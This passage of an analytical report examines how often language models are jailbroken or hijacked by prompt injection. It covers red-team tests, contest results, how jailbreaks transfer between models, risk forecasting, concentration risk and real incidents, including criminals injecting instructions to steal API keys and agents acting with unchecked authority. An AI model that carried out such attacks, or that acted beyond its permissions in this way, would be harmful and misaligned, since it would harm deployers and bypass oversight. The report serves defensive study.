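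The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because FAR.AI never found a jailbreak whose cost it could measure. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. FAR.AI converts this upper limit on the success rate into a lower limit on the cost. The "hundredfold" gap in its publicity comes from comparing this lower limit with Grok's $58. The gap with Gemini is about fiftyfold.

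The limit applies only to attacks from the same pool. FAR.AI left out methods that watch a model's answers and adjust the attack accordingly, because they cost too much to run thousands of times, although they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI's experts have hours to adapt to one target. That largely explains how AISI could break every system it tested while FAR.AI found nothing on two. FAR.AI itself calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". (In June 2026, the month before the test, a US government order had suspended access to Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak.)

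The graders' errors are another reason for caution. When FAR.AI compared the graders with human judgements on 600 answers, they rarely raised a false alarm but missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. The finding that no attack was universal in biology on any of the four models therefore overstates how well that domain is defended. If the graders missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal attack. The misses are probably not random, and the graders did credit ten expert-guided attacks with universal success in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Biology is still probably better defended than the other domains, as AISI also found.

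Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, has objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. That is true, but leaving attacks out of a test can only hide weaknesses. A stronger objection is that FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. An attack can make a model's answers less accurate, so some of the counted successes may have been useless to an attacker. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, this effect disappears as models become more capable. AISI found that jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as answers from models without safeguards, which supports their reply.

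### Open-weight and closed models

All the models in FAR.AI's ranking are closed, which means outsiders can use them only through the provider's service. Open-weight models are much easier to break, by a factor of 15 according to the summary of Davies's talk. According to UK AISI, someone with the model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that others already run.

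FAR.AI's own methods illustrate how easy jailbreaking is. The researchers needed many harmful requests for their test, so they had a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write them. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

The factor of 15 comes from a comparison with well-defended closed models. AISI could break poorly defended closed models about as fast as open-weight ones, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that closed models can be weak too. F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a company that sells security products, reports that some open-weight models are also improving, but others are not. It gives GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a security score of 46.58, about half that of the best model on its July list, although GLM-5.2's capability score is within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8's.

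Weak safeguards matter more on a capable model, and open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In UK AISI's cyber tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months in 2025. A user refused by Fable 5 can therefore wait about half a year and download a model that has roughly the same ability and does not refuse.

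A firm that builds an open-weight model into its product faces a different problem. Its customers cannot alter the parameters on the firm's server to strip out the safeguards, so the firm's risk depends on how well the unaltered model resists hostile text.

### Attacks hidden in outside text

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often prompt injection succeeds, using newer models than FAR.AI tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% and Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. The attackers only supplied text, so a firm's product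 built on a vulnerable model would have the same weakness.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the figure is a probability across 15 different attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% would correspond to about 0.16% per attack and 94.3% to about 17%. These conversions are rough, as the Opus 4.5 results show, but they show a drawback of the measure. A model twice as weak as Nemotron could score at most 100%, so the tracker distinguishes between strong models much better than between weak ones.

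Gray Swan works with several of the companies it ranks. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have helped Nvidia's ranking, since its model finished last on prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions.

Google's models lead in resisting prompt injection, although they did badly in FAR.AI's earlier jailbreak test. The two tests used different generations of Gemini, so Google may have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, or it may be better at keeping a model from following hidden instructions than at keeping it from answering dangerous questions. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, deployers can't safely assume that a model that resists one kind of attack will resist the other.

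Even the better models fail once enough people attack them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, analyse a public contest in which participants hid instructions in the emails, documents and code that an agent reads. Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is harder than hijacking it alone. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least some of the time.

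### Rising, falling or diverging

The best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak for the most serious requests. One sign is AISI's jump from 10 minutes to seven hours. Another is that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested two weeks before their successors, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute these results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic began to deploy in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. The progress has changed the mind of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied such attacks for a decade. He was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

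The weaker models show no comparable improvement. After SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, FAR.AI no longer found universal jailbreaks in biology, but it found as many as before, or more, in every other domain. F5 Labs' security scores for Grok 4.3 conflict, at 16.25 on its July page and 70.28 on its August page. It scored Grok 4.5 at 45.20 in August, so whether the newer model is much safer or much less safe depends on which Grok 4.3 score is right. Both pages show a wide spread between providers, consistent with FAR.AI's and AISI's results.

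The gap between the most and least susceptible models is therefore widening. In 2024 or early 2025, an expert could break a leading model in 10 minutes with a public attack. This is still roughly true for the weakest models and the least defended categories of request, while the strongest models now withstand hours of expert work on the most dangerous requests. Nobody can say precisely how fast the gap is widening, because AISI measured resistance in hours and FAR.AI measured it in dollars. None of these sources weights its results by how many people use each model, so they cannot show whether the average user's model has become safer.

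An attacker who only wants harmful information can switch from a model that refuses to one that complies. FAR.AI rightly concludes that, for this kind of misuse, the weakest capable model determines how well everyone is protected. Someone who wants to misuse a particular bank's assistant, however, must jailbreak the model that the bank chose.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Almost all of these tests cover less than the finished product, though some cover more of it than others. Cisco's leaderboard tests models without extra protection, using both single hostile prompts and long conversations in which an attacker builds up pressure over several messages. Because Cisco sells such protection, its rankings are more useful than any claim it makes about how much danger a product is in. Long conversations are worth testing because Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical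 and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI, by contrast, sent one message and at most a few scripted follow-ups.

FAR.AI's test comes closer to real use because it reached each model through the provider's service, with the provider's own filters in place. It did not include anything that a deployer adds, which can make a large difference. Pangea, another security vendor, analysed more than 300,000 prompt injection attempts. About one in ten got past basic instructions telling the model what not to do, and combining several layers of defence reduced the number of successes by orders of magnitude. Pangea sells such layers and its figures are from 2025, but it is plausible that adding them reduces successful attacks. FAR.AI's cost estimate also leaves out the risk that the provider closes the attacker's account.

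A product can also be less secure than the model inside it. FAR.AI tested plain conversation, without tools or outside documents. If the furniture shop connects the same model to its order system and the courier's notes, it gives attackers ways in that chat tests don't cover. Some providers also sell access to retrain the model, which AISI says can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A clean result for Claude Fable 5 in a chat window is therefore weak evidence that an agent running on it is secure.

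Providers' own reports are hard to compare because they disclose different amounts of testing. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 for prompt injection in four settings: tool use, coding, computer control and web browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, using known attacks, and Google had published no such test for Gemini 3. As a result, the company that discloses the most gets the most alarming headlines. VentureBeat's own headline was that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged, and Google has published no comparable figure.

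None of the tests measures what an attacker would have gained. They count all successful injections equally, whether the agent could only draft a reply or could also pay out money, and all harmful answers equally, whether or not anyone could act on them.

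## Why does the same weakness matter more as adoption grows?

Expected harm is the number of hostile attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by the average loss per success, so a test of the success rate measures only one of the three factors.

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts in a year against products that run on one model, and 0.1% of the attempts succeed, giving 100 successes. A year later, more firms use the model and attackers make one million attempts. Even if the provider has halved the success rate to 0.05%, 500 attempts succeed, five times as many as the year before. The table adds an assumed loss per success.

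| Hostile attempts | Share that succeed | Successes | Assumed loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 500 | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 50 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 50 | $3,000 | $150,000 |

In the third row, total damage falls because the model improves twentyfold while attempts grow only tenfold. In the fourth row, the model improves by the same amount, but total damage rises because each success does three times as much damage.

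Adoption most directly affects the number of attempts. If a steady share of users try to misuse a model, attempts grow with the number of users. Indirect prompt injections grow with the amount of outside text that agents read, which can increase even if no new firms adopt AI. Suppose a firm's agent reads 2,000 emails, reviews and web pages a day, and one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction (both figures are assumptions). The agent would encounter 73 attacks a year. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the firm would suffer one successful attack in a little under three years, and 1,000 such firms would together suffer one a day. The success rate for real attacks is probably lower, because contest participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they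 had to trigger.

Multiplying attempts by a success rate is reasonable only if the rate holds as attempts pile up. In the contest it roughly did. Successes rose in proportion to attempts for all 13 models, and a few curves became steeper after some thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy they could reuse. (The contest lasted three weeks, too short to show what a provider's fixes would do to the curve over a year.)

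Adoption has no clear effect on the success rate of jailbreaks. A popular model attracts more skilled attackers, but it also earns its provider more money to spend on safeguards. Each successful jailbreak causes a larger loss as firms let a model do more, even if the model stays the same.

### From a small test to a large deployment

For the worst kinds of misuse, a single success may be too many, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% for ten attempts, 63% for a thousand, and more than 99.99% for ten thousand.

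Real attempts are not independent, as two hypothetical models illustrate. Against model A, every hostile prompt works one time in a thousand. Against model B, one prompt in a thousand always works and the others never do. A test that tries each of many prompts once would give both models about the same score, 0.1%. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against A, but only a 0.1% chance against B. But once someone finds a prompt that works on B and shares it, everyone who uses it will succeed.

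Real models lie somewhere between A and B. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore proposes trying each harmful request a few times, estimating how the odds of success vary across requests, and using that variation to predict how risk grows with more attempts. Which curve best describes this growth is still unsettled. In experiments on medium-sized open-weight models, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success did not follow the fixed power law reported in earlier work. It also traced one apparent regularity to the small number of prompts in the test set.

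The difficulty is greater for providers, who test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before it answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, describes a way to extrapolate from such tests to deployment. The method estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, even if it refused on the first try. It then uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities, because most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries.

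The forecast relies on the worst query's success rate rising in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 10 queries succeeds one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in a thousand (10⁻³). A hundred times as many queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern holds, the worst of 100,000 queries will have an exponent of −1.5, or about one success in 32, and the worst of ten million will succeed about one time in six. Jones and colleagues fit this rule, which allows a provider to predict a serious failure from a test in which nothing visibly went wrong.

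Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and up to 100,000 generated queries for each substance. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% did. The average error across those forecasts corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This advantage matters because an underestimate may lead a provider to release an unsafe model.

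The forecasts have three limits as predictions of real misuse. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but only a proxy for useful instructions. A deployment of a billion queries is also about 10,000 times larger than any the researchers could check. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that later queries resemble the test queries, but a real attacker studies the refusals and adapts, so the forecast is probably too low for a determined attacker.

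In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the same kind of number with a different method. They create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and use it to estimate how often the original does. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary testing with 500 samples would find no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

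### A thousand firms and one model

The argument so far applies whether attacks hit many different systems or many copies of one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, each has a 1% chance per year that an attacker gets through its model's safeguards and does serious damage. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, usually between 4 and 16, and a year with no failures would occur about once in 23,000 years. If all the firms instead share one weakness, all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years.

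The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases, so concentration changes the formula's result only if it changes the loss per failure. It often raises that loss. Ten failing firms can hire specialists, claim on insurance and send their customers to competitors for a week, but when a thousand fail together, the specialists are busy, the insurers face all the claims at once and the competitors are down too.

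Real firms fall between the two extremes because they add their own filters and permissions. If half of each firm's 1% risk came from its own setup and half from the shared model, about five firms would fail in an ordinary year, and every firm would fail in one year out of 200. A long period without a mass failure would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

Over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who argues that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price losses that spread from one AI provider to many clients. For now, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers limit such risks by excluding them from policies or capping cover at tens of millions of dollars.

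A single firm can do little about this. It may not know how exposed it is, because two vendors can sell different products that run on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that switching between them leaves the shared part of the risk unchanged. The same problem can arise inside one firm if it uses a second copy of a model to check the first one's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt may then fool both.

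Firms also have little reason to choose differently. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sensible individual choices can make everybody worse off even without an attack or a breakdown. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The employers choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the candidate it ranks second. If the second employer used its own ranking instead, it would often get its first choice, because its rival would have hired somebody else. Under fairly general conditions, that first choice is better on average than the second name on a shared list.

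Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two employers will want to use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is almost perfect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both results are about the quality of ordinary decisions, so neither measures what happens when someone deliberately looks for a shared flaw.

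The conflict between private and common interest does carry over to security. In the example of the 1,000 firms, assume that each of the first 50 failures in a year causes a loss of one unit, and each further failure a loss of ten units because help has become scarce. If the firms fail independently, each with a 1% chance, the expected loss is about 10 units a year. Suppose every firm then moves to the same, more robust model, which has a weakness that attackers exploit in 0.8% of years, making all the firms fail together. Each firm is less likely to fail, and the expected number of failures drops from ten to eight, but the expected loss rises to about 76 units.

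### Do rival models fail together?

Concentration would matter less if models from different providers had different weaknesses, because a single attack would then reach only one provider's customers. Most of the evidence on shared weaknesses comes from ordinary mistakes rather than jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

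Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company. If this holds more widely, firms that choose among the few best models get less variety than the number of brands suggests.

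Taking the majority answer from several models is a poor remedy when the models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the correct answer to 98% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

A wrong exam answer is different from a failed safeguard. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small models, each from a separate pretraining run (the long first stage of training, on general text), and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 models, then calculated the correlation between models in the prompts' success rates, where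 1 would mean a perfect match.

Two copies from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, so nearly the same prompts jailbroke both. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

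The similarities between models are more useful to an attacker than the differences the study's title emphasises. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from a separate training run. The prompts worked about 93% as often as on the first model, or 92% if the training data also differed. An attacker who moves to a new target may lose the best attack but keeps most of the good ones. These models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, and nearly all of them learned to refuse from the same examples. Commercial rivals train on different safety data, so their models may share fewer weaknesses.

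Dziemian and colleagues provide evidence from commercial models. They tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. Of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The Opus figures come from just 44 attacks, and they could be inflated if participants adapted ideas that had already worked on other models. Still, the difference between these two results is large. Using several providers seems to help against common attacks on weak models, but much less against the rare attack that beats the strongest model.

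### The attacker's arithmetic

Attackers also choose their targets, and wide adoption changes what is worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the calculation of a criminal who wants money:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

In ordinary software, a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have mostly gone after popular programs.

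The same calculation applies to a jailbreak or injection that works on many firms' assistants. Suppose an attack costs $14,000 to develop, FAR.AI's lower limit for the two strongest models it tested, and each victim brings in $5. The attacker loses $9,000 with 1,000 victims, breaks even at 2,800, and makes a profit of $486,000 at 100,000. The attack can therefore become profitable as adoption grows, even if the model doesn't change. If better safeguards raise the cost tenfold, the break-even point rises to 28,000 victims, but a popular product may have more users than that.

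The number of attempts can rise suddenly, because attackers motivated by money don't bother with an attack until it is profitable. An attacker with many victims can also tolerate an unreliable method. A jailbreak that fails on half of its targets still brings in half as much money as one that always works, although each failure gives the provider another chance to notice.

An attacker has to pay some costs again for each victim. Participants in the contest could see which tools the agent had used and knew the details they needed, but a real attacker has to find these out for each firm. If that work costs $6 per victim and each victim brings in $5, the attack loses money at any scale. So the amount of adapting an attack needs matters as much as the cost of discovering it, and the contest suggests that some attacks need very little. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with minimal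 changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Carlini and colleagues argue that small targets are only temporarily protected. Language models make it cheaper to find flaws, so a criminal may soon profit from attacking thousands of little-used programs that were never worth a human expert's time. Their paper dates from 2025, when models were still worse than experts at finding flaws. By April 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If models also make it cheaper to find attacks on AI products, attackers will care less about how popular a product is, and small businesses will lose the protection of having few users.

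This calculation does not apply to every attacker. Someone who wants dangerous information needs to succeed only once and cannot spread the effort of finding a jailbreak across many victims. The number of firms using the model therefore matters little to them, unless a wider community of users finds and publishes jailbreaks they can copy.

### What growth does for the defence

The best argument against the whole line of reasoning is that a shared model also has a shared repair. When a provider fixes a weakness in a hosted model, it can protect every customer at once. Suppose an exposed firm has a 0.1% chance per day of suffering an attack. If 1,000 firms use one model and the provider fixes it in three days, about three of them suffer an attack. If each firm has its own system with its own flaw and takes 60 days to find and fix it, about 60 do. (All these figures are assumptions.)

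Trout and colleagues regard fast patching as an underappreciated benefit of a fast-moving technology. The only attacks they found that could hit AI agents everywhere at once were demonstrations, and none had lasted or caused a major loss. They also report that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready.

But patching helps only if the provider learns of the attack before most of the damage is done. An automated attack could reach all 1,000 firms on the first day. Users can't report an injection that is concealed from them, like those in Dziemian's contest, and developers can't patch open-weight copies that others run. Fast repair therefore protects well only against attacks that spread slowly and visibly.

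Wide use also helps providers find rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000, but it would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily. A provider that monitors its traffic could learn from the first few cases and protect other users, though the failure would still affect those who encountered it before the fix. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method in this way during a deployment, tracking the highest probability of failure seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to a serious failure.

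Another objection is that a jailbreak may add little harm if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. If 100 people use jailbreaks to get harmful instructions, and 90 of them could have got equally good ones from an open-weight model, the jailbreaks account for only ten cases of additional harm. This is a good reason to discount many jailbreaks that only produce text. The objection is much weaker when the best model can do something that weaker ones cannot, and it doesn't apply when the attacker wants access to a particular firm's system. As firms move from chatbots to agents, it applies to a smaller share of the possible harm.

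### When total harm falls

Total harm falls when the drop in average harm per attempt more than offsets the growth in attempts. If attempts double every year, the success rate multiplied by the average loss per successful attack has to fall by more than half each year for total harm to fall.

Trout and colleagues made a rough comparison between the growth of AI incidents in general and the growth of AI use. They combined news reports, lawsuits, account bans and moderation records into an index of incidents, and user numbers, computing volume and business spending into an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, use grew about 19-fold and incidents nearly fourfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by 80%. That rate would have had to fall by about 95% to keep total incidents level.

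The index can't show how much harm jailbreaks do. It covers three years and all kinds of failure, and it counts banned accounts, including some whose owners the provider stopped in time. Firms rarely publicise their failures, so the true number of incidents may be growing faster than the index shows. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio of incidents to use with different data sets left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the decline seems fairly robust, though its size is much less certain. When they compared only OpenAI's moderation records with messages sent to ChatGPT, the ratio fell by just 12% between 2024 and 2025, perhaps partly because the company had become better at detecting violations.

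A fall in total harm is most plausible where providers concentrate their defences, as they do for biological misuse, because jailbreaks there now take many times more effort than they did. It is least plausible for agents that handle money or private records at many firms, where attempts and losses can grow together. Deployers can still limit the harm because they decide what an agent may do. If a shop doubles its assistant's workload but halves the largest refund it can pay, its maximum loss from refund fraud stays about the same, provided that attacks do not succeed more often.

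## What harm have jailbreaks done outside the laboratory?

Hackers have used jailbroken models to break into companies and government agencies. The rate of harmful jailbreaks is hard to estimate because nobody has counted either the harmful jailbreaks or the attempts across the industry. Existing counts mainly cover news reports, banned accounts and software flaws.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from the annual AI Index survey cited by the security consultancy RockCyber. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. But the database covers every kind of AI harm, including a lot of deepfake fraud, so its growth cannot show whether harmful jailbreaks have become more common.

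The totals also depend on who searches for incidents and where they look. MIT notes that the database relies on submissions from the public and experts. In early 2026 the editor of the AI Incident Database searched Balkan news sources for incidents that earlier searches had missed, which adds entries even if incidents have not become more frequent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor based on news articles that lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by the end of July. One of the OECD's entries, a lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT, has nothing to do with jailbreaks.

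Providers can see misuse that never reaches the news. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the company concedes better detection may explain part of the increase.

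Those 832 accounts cannot be used to estimate a jailbreak rate either. Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their owners had done. A ban also shows only that someone broke the usage policy. The model may have refused the worst requests, or helped with code that looked harmless and needed no jailbreak.

Counting the jailbreak prompts that people post online would not measure the harm they have done. A posted prompt may have a thousand users or none, and it may have stopped working the day after it was posted.

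Firms have little reason to publicise a successful attack, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, found no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Some successful attacks also go unrecorded because the victim never notices them. Estimates of the total therefore depend heavily on the share assumed to become public. If 20 harmful jailbreaks become public in a year, the true number is 200 if one in ten comes to light, or 20,000 if one in a thousand does.

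### Flaws that need a model to trigger them

Software security has better records than AI safety because programmers have long logged known vulnerabilities in public databases. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anybody has. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used three of these databases to find out how many flaws in AI software depend on a language model.

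Five security researchers examined by hand the records of 2,888 vulnerabilities linked to 230 open-source AI components, tracing how an attacker's input could lead to damage. They judged 2,772 of them unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in software built around models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything. In one case, a program ran malicious code hidden in a model file as soon as it loaded the file. Only 41 vulnerabilities, or 1.4%, required an action by the model itself.

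One of the 41 cases was in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression into its plan for searching a database. The surrounding program then evaluated the expression without checking it, which could give the attacker control of the computer. In 20 of the 41 cases, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated. In seven it ran database queries from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in the details of a privileged action. In the last seven, the software displayed or processed the model's output unsafely.

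These flaws are few, but just over half are rated "critical", the highest severity, a larger share than among other vulnerabilities. The size of the gap is unclear because the study gives two sets of figures. In the abstract, the gap is 15.5 percentage points compared with other flaws in AI software and 30.3 compared with conventional flaws. In the body, it is 28.8 and 35.1.

They are also hard to repair. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of AI repair tools and models, and 16 of the combinations could not repair any flaw in at least one category. On average, 72% of the attempted repairs passed the security tests but failed the tests of normal function, or the reverse, so a repair that stops an attack may also break the feature.

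Severity measures how bad an attack could be, so none of the 41 is evidence that anyone was harmed. The sample also covers only open-source components listed on one bug bounty platform, where researchers earn money for reporting flaws, so it leaves out most of what deployers run. It would not include, for example, a furniture shop's own code for connecting its assistant to the refund system. Even so, in an earlier collection that Ma and colleagues cite, a similarly small share of vulnerabilities required a model (11 of 1,229). Most recorded security flaws in AI software are ordinary flaws that a more robust model would not fix.

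### Demonstrations and harm in practice

Many alarming reports about AI agents describe attacks that researchers carried out to show they were possible. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) separates these demonstrations from incidents that happened in real use. It covers 199 incidents involving agents, from the start of 2025 to October 2026.

| | Demonstrated attacks | Incidents in the wild |
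|---|---|---|
| Total | 89 | 72 |
| With an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

(The other 38 incidents belong to neither group.)

Researchers demonstrated the prompt injections mostly on products that companies had already released. The injections exposed data in 44 cases and made unauthorised changes to systems in 27. These results show that people could have been harmed, which is useful to a firm deciding whether to buy the product, but they do not show that anyone was harmed.

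In real use, agents mostly caused harm without an attacker. Many of their failures came from what the catalogue calls unchecked authority, meaning that a person doing the same job would have needed confirmation or had narrower permissions. For instance, coding agents published internal screenshots through employees' accounts. Incidents without an attacker grew from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker grew from 50 to 59. Most of the growth in agent incidents therefore did not come from jailbreaks or injections.

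Prompt injection attacks may be more common than public reports suggest. An agent that deletes a database is hard to miss, but an injection that leaks a password may look like normal activity. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied had to conceal their attacks from the user. Criminals also don't publish their successful attacks, whereas researchers have a career incentive to do so.

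A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are. Its largest block of records came from one independent research site, companies that disclose problems well appear more often than those that don't, and successful defences rarely appear. InjecAgent, a common laboratory test with 1,054 prompt injection cases, covers only three of the twelve types of setting in which the registry records agent failures.

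### What deployers have lost

The clearest recorded loss to deployers is the theft of their API keys. An API key works like a password that the provider uses to identify and bill a customer. Deployers' software needs the key every time it calls the model, so the system that an attacker is trying to manipulate can often access it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers who used prompt injection to extract production keys from firms that resell access to models through LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different providers. The number of attackers suggests that the two cases in the table undercount the instances of harm from prompt injection in real use.

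A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic labels GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating software. The system then revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several model providers, and the group used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. In a later campaign, the group took a method that had worked once and tried it, with small changes, on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A weakness shared by many deployers is valuable to attackers because they can reuse a method in this way, although these attempts did not necessarily succeed. The group also wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

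Someone who steals a key can sell it or run other attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider's records will show the owner's name. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands ransoms, used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Prompt injection is one way to steal a key, but probably not the most common. The ShinyHunters affiliates got theirs in an ordinary break-in, and Anthropic reports that most of the compromised access supplying the black market comes from customers who accidentally left keys in public code, apps or websites.

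Deployers can also lose a model they depend on after somebody else jailbreaks it, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The Instagram accounts

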